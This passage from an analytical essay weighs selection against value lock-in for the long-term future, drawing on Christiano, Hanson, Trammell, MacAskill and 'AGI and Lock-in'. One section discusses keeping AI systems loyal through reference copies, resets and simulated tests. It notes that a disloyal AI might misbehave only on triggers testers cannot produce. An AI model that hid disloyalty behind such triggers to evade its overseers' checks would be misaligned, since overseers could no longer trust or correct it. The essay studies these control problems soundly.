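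This should encourage some altruists. Christiano thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. For him, extra resources would be worth nearly as much to a vast civilisation as to a small one, so γ would be close to zero. For a selfish person, extra resources lose their value much sooner. Growth therefore favours people with Christiano's kind of altruism, but it equally favours anyone who wants as many paperclips, or as many copies of themselves, as possible.

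Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, payoff functions can matter even without rapid growth. In their most compelling example, an overly optimistic trader comes to dominate the market by saving too much. Such saving can result from a mistaken forecast as well as from patience.

Something similar may happen to firms. Blume and Easley's survey reports a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of surviving forever. After long enough, practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits. Since these firms lasted without serving their owners best, the result gives some reason to doubt that long-lived institutions will keep working for their founders.

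### Attitudes to risk

A patient agent can still lose out by taking too much risk. Dai gives an example in a comment on *Evolved Desires*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. Cautious creatures leave 100 offspring each. Risky ones leave either 1 or 1,000, with equal probability, and all those in the same generation get the same result. The risky type averages about 500 offspring, five times as many as the cautious type. But a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the risky population by only 1,000, while the cautious population grows 10,000-fold over two generations. The risky type has a 17% chance of being ahead after ten generations and less than a 0.1% chance after a hundred. If each creature's luck were independent, the risky type would easily outgrow the cautious type.

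Hanson concludes that selection favours creatures that treat shared risks as if they valued the logarithm of their numbers, which makes them quite cautious. Carl Shulman disagrees, arguing that a lineage that wants as much of the reachable universe as possible should value a 1% chance of getting all of it as highly as a certain 1% share. He points out that the standard proof relies on an endless series of gambles, whereas the universe is finite and a few early contests might settle everything. Dai's example supports Shulman on what such a lineage should choose, because the risky option maximises the expected number of descendants, but Hanson is right about which type will probably be around after many gambles.

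Some altruists are good savers because they have a low γ, but this also makes them more willing to take such gambles. Someone who thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good would choose the risky option every time, and would nearly always end up with a negligible share. Spreading resources over many independent projects avoids most of this danger, but doesn't reduce risks that hit every project at once.

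### An economy without wages

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality grows over generations unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that this probably hasn't been true so far but probably will be in the future. Until now, extra capital has raised wages and lowered the return on capital, since a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Once machines can do all the work, they stay useful however many there are. The share of income going to owners of capital, historically 20–40%, then rises towards 100%.

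Trammell lists four traits of those who would end up with most of the wealth in such an economy. They start out richest and save the most. They invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, like Hanson's cautious creatures. They are also willing and able to bind themselves and their heirs to this way of saving and investing. High birth rates no longer help much, because children bring in no wages and divide the inheritance.

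On this view, a family trust and a charity with equally strict rules would do equally well, whatever their owners want. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell considers this minimum nearly meaningless if returns are many times higher, and says that foundations can largely get around it anyway. Higher returns would let a foundation keep growing, but would not protect its share of total wealth. After about 20 years, a foundation that gave away 5% a year would have half as much as a trust that started with the same amount and gave nothing, even if both earned 50% a year.

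Trammell does not think this outcome is inevitable. Selection favours patience only if laws let savers keep what they save. A steep enough worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from growing, and he expects redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. If governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, selection would favour high birth rates instead of patience.

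One reader of the essay, citing an argument by Beren Millidge, objects that today's rich may not keep their share even without such laws. Rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which ones to buy. Human owners could save diligently and still see their share of all capital fall to roughly zero. In Blume and Easley's index, too, good information can outweigh patience.

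### Fanatics and hesitation

Christiano's optimism requires most patient people to have decent values. Crawford points out that religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists have also cared strongly about the long-term future. In the three-group simulation described earlier, "aligned longtermists", who care about the future and roughly share Christiano's values, see their share rise and then fall. The fanatics start as the smallest group and grow fastest.

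The fanatics overtake the aligned group after about five periods. When the aligned group peaks, after about eight periods, the fanatics already make up half the population. By period 20 the aligned group is back to about 1%. If the two groups grew equally fast, the aligned group would keep its initial five-to-one lead and end up with 83% of the population. Patient fanatics are therefore a minor problem for Christiano's view unless they also grow faster.

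Crawford wrongly says that a group with a 10% advantage grows from 1% to 5% of the population in seven periods. His equation gives about 17 periods, as in the earlier example, and after seven the group has only 2%. The mistake makes patience seem to spread more than twice as fast as it does, but it does not affect the simulation with fanatics.

Crawford thinks it implausible that any one fanatical group would stay ahead indefinitely. In another of his simulations, the aligned group starts at 5% and always grows at 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns growing at 2 and grow at only 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group outgrows the aligned group in every period, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92, and after one full round the aligned group has about 95% of the population. Nazism followed a similar pattern, growing very fast and then collapsing. Crawford worries that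 fear and crisis could keep producing such movements, and that a fanatical minority might seize power before its growth slowed.

He also argues that conscientious people who care about the whole future will be slow to take radical or irreversible steps, because they have more to lose from a mistake, know how little they can foresee, and doubt whether they would still endorse their values after more thought. Meanwhile, a politician with no interest in the distant future may reshape institutions for personal gain, with effects that last for centuries.

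How much an altruist loses by hesitating depends on whether she ever stops. If she keeps her money idle for ten years while everyone else's grows by 5% a year, her share of the total falls by about 39%. Once her money grows as fast as theirs, her share stops falling. If she were permanently reluctant to use the most profitable technologies, her money would keep growing more slowly than theirs and her share would shrink towards zero. Even a short delay could be ruinous if others used it to seize something they could keep permanently.

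### Help that reaches rivals

Hanson thinks selection will favour more than patience. In *On Evolved Values*, another Overcoming Bias post, he predicts that our descendants will know explicitly that they value having more descendants, and will value little else. Humans have a jumble of desires that led to reproduction in the environments where they evolved. He argues that a creature that directly wants descendants can better work out how to have them in varied and changing environments. He expects this outcome under any government that leaves room for selection. If a democracy decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are best at influencing it.

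This is a good argument that explicit planners will beat agents that act from habit, but Christiano already accepts that. It does not show that a planner who wants descendants for their own sake would beat one who wants them to do something else later.

Hanson's more troubling question is whether having more public-spirited acts today really makes civilisation better off. Someone who builds a useful bridge or invents something helps their rivals as well as themselves. If the traits behind such acts reproduce less than rival traits as a result, there will be fewer such acts in future.

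Suppose two groups of equal wealth both grow by 3% a year. One starts building bridges, which takes one percentage point off its own growth but adds two points to both groups' growth. The builders now grow by 4% a year and the others by 5%. After a century the builders are 50 times as rich as they were, compared with 19 times if they had built nothing. But the others are 131 times as rich, and the builders' share of the total has fallen from half to 28%.

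The builders could avoid this by charging tolls, building only where their own group benefits most, or refusing to build until the others contribute. A patient altruist could also invest the money and build later. None of this helps someone who wants to give freely to whoever needs help most, since some recipients will be competitors.

### How much an altruist can give away

Someone who acts for future interests can keep her share of total wealth without reinvesting everything, because other people consume too. Her wealth only has to grow as fast as the average. With a return of 5%, an altruist who lived on her wages could give away 2% of her fortune every year without her share shrinking relative to owners who consumed 2% of theirs. If value drift among her successors diverted 0.5% a year to other purposes, she could give away 1.5%. She would also need secure property and sound investments,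 and would have to avoid gifts that mainly enriched her rivals.

This allowance shrinks over time. The owners who consume most lose share, so average consumption falls towards that of the most patient owner left. Against rivals who consume nothing, an altruist who gives away 0.1% a year would lose half her relative wealth in about 700 years. A charity founded today can ignore that, but over a million years its relative wealth would fall to practically nothing.

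She may prefer to wait anyway. As long as her resources grow faster than the cost of helping people, she can do more good by giving later, even if she counts every century equally. But she helps nobody until she starts giving, and from then on her wealth grows more slowly than that of anyone who reinvests everything. If she owned 99% of all wealth and began giving away 2% a year, someone who owned the other 1% and kept reinvesting all of it would match her wealth in about 240 years.

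A patient altruist can therefore keep up with her rivals for centuries, but she can keep giving indefinitely only if they also spend. Trammell suggests a legal minimum on spending to limit inequality. If every owner had to spend at least 2% a year, she could give away 2% a year forever without falling behind. The rule would have to apply even to owners who moved their capital to international waters or outer space. Trammell expects new technology to let large amounts of capital operate there, outside any country's jurisdiction.

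## The view that competition will end and values will be locked in

A permanent rule about spending would need a permanent enforcer, and no state has come close to lasting that long. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such an enforcer possible. They assume that AGI costs no more than human workers, but they don't assume that it is superintelligent.

The argument has three steps. People could record a detailed set of values and preserve it without losing any information. They could then build an institution of AI systems that would competently pursue those values until something outside it intervened. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up that institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

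All three steps are about what is feasible. Whether anyone would do it is a separate question that they discuss only briefly. They grant that someone could reasonably expect life to evolve towards maximal reproduction instead, or moral reflection to lead everyone to the same goal.

Such an institution could stop selection because it would remove two of Lewontin's conditions. Exact copies do not vary, and if a variant did arise, a power that nobody can challenge could stop it from outgrowing the rest.

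### Storing values in minds

The Bible's writers still influence people today, but nobody can ask them about embryo research, and they didn't write down enough of their views for anyone to work out their answer. The founders of a future institution could avoid this problem by storing their values in minds. If mind uploading works, they could leave copies of themselves for later generations to consult. If it doesn't, they could train an AI system on a huge amount of data about themselves and discuss with it how to handle difficult cases.

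Almost any values could be locked in, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, a commitment to democracy, or whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The few exceptions include the principle that nobody should fix values permanently.

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and bits occasionally flip by accident. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, and Finnveden worked out an answer. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory that gives each bit a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day. At that rate, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping in a billion years.

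Suppose the computer keeps three copies of each bit and resets all three to the majority value once a day. A bit is then lost only if two copies flip on the same day, but a petabyte would still end up with one or two million errors. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

Earthquakes and careless technicians can destroy a whole computer, so Finnveden also proposes keeping copies at five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that the five sites will never all fail at once in a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

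These figures assume the failures are independent. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year of an event that destroys all the sites at once, the data has only a 37% chance of lasting a billion years, however many copies each site holds. Error correction can practically eliminate data loss from small accidents, but it doesn't protect against worldwide catastrophes or deliberate attacks.

Trammell also asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it might need to protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He added that random errors could act like cancer and split a civilisation into factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. If so, the civilisation's rivals would also have to devote resources to error correction, even if they didn't care about preserving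 their values.

### Keeping the values in force

An intact record of the values does not guarantee that anyone will act on them, because, as Bostrom noted, minds can change as they learn. If the AI systems that run the institution kept their goals in a separate part of their design, the founders could protect that part with error correction and let the rest change. Human values instead seem to consist of many intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experiences can alter. Most of the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* are for AI systems whose values could change in the same way.

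One safeguard is to keep an untouched copy of the original AI. In a hard case, the institution starts the copy, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The copy could also check whether the original AI's successors still have the goals they started with.

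However, the original would know nothing about the world it had to judge, and whoever briefed it could influence its ruling. The institution could therefore start several copies, brief them in different ways and have them debate the case. If each of five judges independently had a 10% chance of reaching a corrupted verdict, the majority would be corrupted 0.9% of the time, and adding more judges would lower that chance.

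The institution could often reset AI systems with routine jobs to a tested state, erasing whatever they had learned since. An AI working as an engineer on a long project would need to keep its memory, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. Testers could also put an AI through thousands of simulated crises and try to read its thoughts. But a disloyal AI might misbehave only when it saw something no tester could produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To prevent this, the institution would need to supervise the AI whenever anything unprecedented happened, or understand its internal workings well enough to detect the disloyalty in advance.

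Nobody yet knows how to give AI systems goals this reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the founders would face an easier problem than today's AI developers. Their AI would only have to be as capable as a human, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid anything better. This reply works only for founders who are already dominant, since a country still competing with rivals would risk falling behind if it limited its own AI.

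Wei Dai pointed out that some errors would pass every check. Suppose a civilisation has permanently committed itself to creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a new arrangement of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it seem right. A majority vote among the judges can correct errors they make independently, but not one they all make, so they would approve the new arrangement. The civilisation might then fill space with something worthless by its own standards.

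Finnveden broadly agreed. He guessed that a competent, open-minded civilisation that tried to reason correctly would probably succeed. One that cared only about avoiding change could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs and ban them all from doing philosophy, though he thought this would be a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could ban philosophy and keep technology, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible. If the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the universe's potential value, few people would want to use it.

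Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the rest of their technical case. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift.

### Remaining threats

An institution that never drifted would still have to survive disasters and enemies. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. AI systems running on nuclear power would not need plants and would be immune to biological diseases. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution would have to leave the Earth to last longer than that. A civilisation that had stopped all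 technological progress to prevent drift might be unable to leave.

To guard against rebels, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would drop to $7 trillion in about 26 years.

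Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing comparable power or leaving to settle parts of space it did not control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain here about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might be disastrous in a centralised one.

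They consider alien civilisations the most likely cause of any eventual disruption to the institution. Aliens could be more powerful than the institution when they first meet, but that is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have made travel impossible between all but the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again, and could last until it ran out of usable energy.

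### How low the risk must be

An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, if its risk of failure in each century, p, satisfies (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.5. That makes p about 0.007%, or one in 14,400. For an even chance of lasting a trillion years, the risk must be one in 14 billion per century. A state with a 1% risk per century would be extraordinarily stable by historical standards, but it would have an even chance of lasting only about 6,900 years.

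Ord has estimated that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. An institution that faced the same risk from natural disasters each century, and no other risks, would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To be likely to last that long, it would have to withstand natural disasters better than humanity does and keep every other risk extremely low.

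Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without changing at all. They also think it more likely than not, aliens aside, that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

*Until the stars burn out*, a post on LessWrong, uses a formula to argue that lock-in may end sooner than people assume. If the risk of lock-in ending is k each year, its expected duration is 1/k − 1 years, so a risk of one in a million gives 999,999 years. The post's rough guess is that k is between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion. This risk includes cases where an AI abandons some state of affairs because it has found a better way to achieve the same goal. That would not end value lock-in, since the AI's values would be unchanged.

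Uncertainty about k makes the expected duration much longer. If k is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion, the expected duration is about 500 billion years, because half of such institutions would last about a trillion years on average. The average risk, about one in 200,000, would suggest a duration of only 200,000 years. The expected duration can therefore be long even if most attempts at lock-in fail early.

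### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that could lock in values with or without an AI-enforced constitution. Death limits a ruler's influence, but mind uploading or medicine might remove that limit. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Ending ageing might not change much by itself. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Dictators usually lose power in other ways, and Stalin's copies are meant to prevent those. But the copies might not stay loyal, because human goals are partly selfish. Each copy would want its own comfort and status, and might want to be in charge.

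A ruler who designed his subjects could avoid that problem. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely loved him would not need secret police. Democracies could also lock in their values this way. If moral progress happens partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views, parents who made sure their children shared their morals would end it.

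People may also learn to modify themselves. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to any future evidence, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Once one person had done this, others might face strong pressure to follow. Some changes would also remove the wish to undo them. Someone who chose to obey a teacher, and to want to go on obeying him, would probably never reverse the choice. These changes matter for the long term mainly if the people who make them also hold power for a very long time.

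The other mechanisms remove sources of disruption. New inventions have often overturned established powers, but they will stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it ever will. Advanced AI would also help rulers foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. If one country or person controlled the world, foreign rivals could no longer force change, although strong defences might instead preserve a balance among several powers.

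MacAskill particularly fears a single dictator. People who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to answer arguments against his moral views. A dictator could still choose to reflect or to give up power, so his takeover alone would not lock in the outcome.

MacAskill thinks that this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through events other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. It would fall by a third on average if the future had a one-in-three chance of becoming completely settled and nothing changed otherwise. It would also fall by a third if every possible outcome moved 18% closer to the average. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it is consistent with either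 of these very different scenarios.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could achieve permanent stability in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

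Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. The table shows the chance of surviving if that risk is 10% in the first period.

| Risk of losing power | After 10 periods | After 100 periods | After 1,000 periods | Forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero | 0% |
| Falls to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |
| Halves each period | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

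If the risk halves each period, the risks of all future periods add up to only 20%, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few periods. In the middle row, the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit, and the regime is certain to fall eventually. Its fall is also certain if there is a risk that nobody can reduce below some minimum, such as attack by aliens.

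But a regime can shape most of the future without lasting forever. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the last, so 17 periods cover more than a million years. Even if the risk stayed at 10% per period, the leaders would have a 17% chance of lasting that long, and a 2% chance of lasting a trillion years.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill adds that a group's control can become more extensive as well as last longer. The group might begin by protecting only its own position and later fix particular laws and values, without ever having had a long-term plan. Good arrangements could develop in the same way. A country leading in AI might pause development for a month, decide it needed longer, and extend the pause.

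### Whether anyone would do it

Some past rulers wanted permanent control. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion returned and his successors demolished many of the monuments. MacAskill points to later purges, including Pope Innocent III's crusade to eliminate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 of them died, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

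Less fanatical people may also have reasons to attempt lock-in. Anyone who cares how the future goes might fear that someone worse will lock in their values first. AI could also compress centuries of political and technological change into a few years, so leaders who only wanted to stay in power until they died might need a far more stable state than any that exists now. Once they had built it, making it last much longer might take little extra effort.

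Even a small yearly chance of lock-in makes it likely over a long enough period. If a civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that lasts a million years, it will enter one after about 1,000 years on average, and will spend about 99.9% of its time in such states. The argument fails if something keeps lock-in very unlikely forever, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that this would itself be a kind of stability.

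They expect disagreement between powers to be a bigger obstacle than cost, but AI might help with that too. Two countries that did not trust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, if each could verify what the systems would do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that such agreements could continue even if both sides came to regret them.

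The usual advice is therefore to put off any permanent agreement until people know more. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting would make some good deals impossible. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with all of space, and each values all of it at 100 and half of it at 90. A promise to share is worth 90 to each country, while the gamble is worth 50 on average. Once it is clear which country will win, that country would get 100 by refusing to share, so it has no reason to agree.

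Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes some protections. The parties would have to show that they understood the deal, they could stake only a limited fraction of future resources, and deals that were clearly misconceived when made could be cancelled. The cancellation rule could undermine the scheme, because the winner would have an incentive to claim that the deal had been a mistake. One reader of the proposal thought the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build a joint "consensus" AI.

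Without such an agreement, rivalry might continue. In a further reply about *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden accepted that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in. But he also sees a non-trivial chance that the powers would set up a compromise institution, or that each would stabilise its own values and their relations would become predictable. He finds these outcomes plausible largely because he has heard no strong argument for being confident in any particular alternative.

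## The view that competition will continue and no lock-in will last

Robin Hanson thinks forecasts of lock-in put too much faith in design. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he grants that people's plans have often changed the details of history, but argues that competition and selection best explain its overall trends. He means selection among species, cultures, nations, empires, firms and political factions as well as organisms. He forecasts the future the same way, and doubts that a single AI will ever make competition irrelevant.

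Hopeful writers usually rely on design rather than selection. H. G. Wells used selection to reach the dystopia of *The Time Machine*, but in his *Things to Come*, planners end destructive competition and build a utopia. Hanson traces this preference for design to our forager ancestors, who he says made important decisions by consensus. He thinks people return to forager attitudes as they get richer. One of his readers objected that foragers left no written records to support this picture. The origin of the preference doesn't show that design will fail, which Hanson argues separately by appealing to decay.

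### Rot

Hanson uses "rot" for the tendency of complex systems to become more fragile and harder to adapt as they age. Firms, legal systems and large computer programs rot because they change their own structure to suit new conditions, and each change tends to make later ones harder. This differs from wear in a chair, whose owner can replace the worn parts. The one clear exception Hanson knows of is generalist species, which have kept their ability to adapt for very long periods although their individual members age. He suspects that preventing rot in these species required large evolutionary trade-offs, because otherwise individual organisms would not age either.

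A world government strong enough to control competition would be an extremely complex system. Hanson expects it to forbid settlement of other stars, since distant colonies could become rivals. He expects the government to then slowly decay, causing civilisation to decline with it. In his view, either competition will continue or it will stop and a long decline will follow.

Hanson's point about colonies assumes that a government could not trust its settlers. The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could send exact copies of its own AI systems, which would be much less likely to rebel than human colonists. Hanson's argument therefore depends on whether these systems would rot too.

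Today's software is a useful test because anyone can copy it exactly. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson still maintained that large programs inevitably rot. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for the personal computers of the time, and after decades of patches it runs much of the internet and is the basis of Android phones. Lemire says it has become thousands of times more flexible.

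Hanson replies in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing a system's content, which people can change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't change on its own. He thinks Linux has lasted because its architecture suits a stable problem. When a problem changes too much, programmers have to start again.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Unless we can tell beforehand which architectures suit their problems, any program that lasts can be called a good match and any that fails a bad one. The reply also lends some support to the view that lock-in can last, because an institution with one fixed purpose and enough power to keep its surroundings stable might last as Linux has.

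### Immortality and alien rivals

MacAskill argues in his book that AGI could make backups of itself and so preserve its values for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that an agent can live forever and still change its mind. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that immortality doesn't give an agent power over others. Biologists used to think that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time.

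Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce a permanent ruler with stable values. This is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. He has long been sceptical of it.

His examples show that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. They are less effective against the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies on deliberate safeguards that no firm or nation has ever had, such as consulting an untouched copy of the original AI.

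Even a ruler whose values never changed would eventually meet competitors. Hanson expects "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand and take over the space they reach, to arrive in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still count a billion years of fixed values as lock-in, so they and Hanson disagree mostly about how much a billion years matters.

Alien civilisations are a greater problem for a government that forbids space settlement. After a billion years in one solar system, it would face neighbours who had spent that time gathering resources, and it would probably lose any conflict with them. Civilisations that expanded would then hold most of space, even if many of those that stayed at home had kept their values perfectly.

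### The cost of checking successors

Another argument for continued competition, which doesn't depend on anything decaying, starts from Christiano's claim that patient agents can copy whatever strategy wins and use the resources they gain to pursue their own values later. This works only if whoever eventually uses them still holds those values, and ensuring that takes time and resources. An agent that cares less about its successors' values can skip some of the checks and build more successors sooner.

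The same applies to anything else that might change an agent's values. Some people give to charity while young because they fear they will stop wanting to. Some devout people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. Both groups give up opportunities in order to stay as they are. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but a few of those colonies became so powerful that the parent country gained lasting influence through them.

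People who make this argument use the term "autopoietic agents" for beings whose actions increase the expected number and influence of similar beings in the future. The definition concerns behaviour, not motives, so it covers both self-promoting entities that succeed in multiplying and a paperclip-maker that expands first and makes its paperclips later.

If an autopoietic agent passes on its values with higher fidelity, a larger share of its successors will hold them, but it can have fewer successors. Competition favors the level of fidelity that best balances these effects, which may be well below the maximum.

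For example, careful agents might keep their values perfectly and grow by 2% a year, while careless agents grow by 2.1% but 0.05% of them drift to other values each year. Any given set of values then grows by 2.05% a year among careless agents, faster than among careful ones.

If the values of 0.2% of careless agents drifted each year, a given set of values would grow at only 1.9% a year among them, more slowly than among careful agents. But careless agents as a group would still outgrow careful ones, because those that had drifted would keep growing at 2.1% with their new values. Indifference to fidelity would therefore spread, and the constant supply of new values would give selection more variation to act on.

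This is a serious problem for Christiano's altruists, who would have to preserve their values through a huge amount of growth and redesign. A fanatic, such as a paperclip-maker determined never to change, would have to spend resources on the same checks, so it is less likely to end up with the whole universe.

Supporters of the argument point out that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. This is weak evidence, since strict regimes may have fallen behind for other reasons, such as badly run economies.

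### Whether error correction removes the cost

Those who think lock-in could last can reply that preserving values faithfully will take few resources. Storage would need little if, as Finnveden suggested, only a few crucial files needed many backups. An advanced civilisation might also have so much computing power that it could check every successor ten times over with a tiny fraction of it. Skipping the checks would be foolish if a disloyal successor might attack its maker. On this view, once an agent has learned how to pass on its values, doing so at each upgrade takes almost no further effort.

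Error correction does answer the point about resources for an agent that only copies itself, because it ensures that the copy contains the same bits as the original. A new design contains different bits, so somebody has to work out whether it will pursue the same goals. If an AI's goals are spread through a large neural network, the AI may not know how its structure produces them. The problem may also get harder as minds improve. A superintelligence could perhaps verify a mind of human ability in five minutes, but it might need much longer to verify another superintelligence.

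An agent could avoid this problem by refusing all redesign, but rivals would overtake it as long as there were better designs to find. Even short delays can leave an agent far behind when growth is fast. If everyone's resources double each month, and a careful agent stops growing for an extra month to test each new design, after ten designs it has 1/1,024 as much as a careless rival that started level. In an economy that doubles every 20 years, the same ten months would leave it only about 3% behind.

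The advantage of carelessness also depends on the supply of unclaimed resources. Supporters of the argument conjecture that low fidelity wins near a "boundary", where agents can still claim resources such as unsettled star systems or untried kinds of mind. Higher fidelity should win where every resource has an owner and populations can't grow on average. After technological maturity, there would also be no better designs to check. The argument for carelessness winning is therefore much stronger for the period of rapid change than for the settled era that might follow, although selection during the rapid change could determine which values remained to be preserved.

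An institution without rivals could take as long as it liked over each design. Those who expect competition to continue usually reply that its departments and copies would still compete for influence within it, and that suppressing all internal competition might cause the institution to deteriorate.

### Path dependence without lock-in

Even if competition never ends, what people do now may still affect the outcome, because no single type of agent is bound to win. An agent's environment consists largely of other agents, and many different combinations of strategies can be stable, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to change strategy.

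An early accident can have a lasting effect even if competition never stops. Suppose agents follow one of two trading conventions, A or B, meet at random, and can trade only with others who follow the same convention. A trade is worth 1 to each partner under A and 1.2 under B. If more than about 55% of agents follow A, they do better on average because they find partners more often. So if chance gives A that large a share early on, A takes over even though B is more productive.

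Living things, for example, still carry peculiar features inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. An observer at the time could have predicted that some features would last, but not which ones.

This kind of influence resembles the influence parents have over their descendants. On this view, people can't count on machines to keep serving human wishes through endless redesign, so they should try to create successors whose flourishing would be good in itself. Advanced uploads would be one example, since they would start out with human values.

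### How long companies last

If organisations rot, older ones should fail more often. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They treated a company as born when it first reported sales in their database and as dead when it stopped. The risk of death was roughly the same at every age, except that fewer companies than expected died in their first few years. About half disappeared within ten years. Estimates of this half-life range from 7 to 12 years, largely because statistical methods differ in how they treat companies that were still alive in 2009.

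British companies seem to disappear at about the same rate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 companies survived the 70 years after 1948. If the yearly risk was constant, that implies a half-life of about 11 years.

These figures neither support nor refute rot. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths in the North American data, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A buyer may want a company because it is doing well, and much of it may carry on under the new owner.

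A constant average risk can also hide ageing. Suppose each company's own risk doubles every ten years, but some companies are much more fragile than others from the start. The fragile ones disappear early and leave a sturdier group behind. If fragility follows an exponential distribution, with many sturdy companies and a few very fragile ones, the two effects can cancel exactly. Half of the remaining companies then disappear every ten years, just as they would if none aged. In some other datasets, the risk falls until companies are 20 or 30 years old and then begins to rise.

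The constant rate also does not fit the oldest companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies with a yearly risk of about 10%, some 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, including Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company that dated from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. A few organisations evidently face much lower risks than the average listed company, at least for a long time.

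### How long states last

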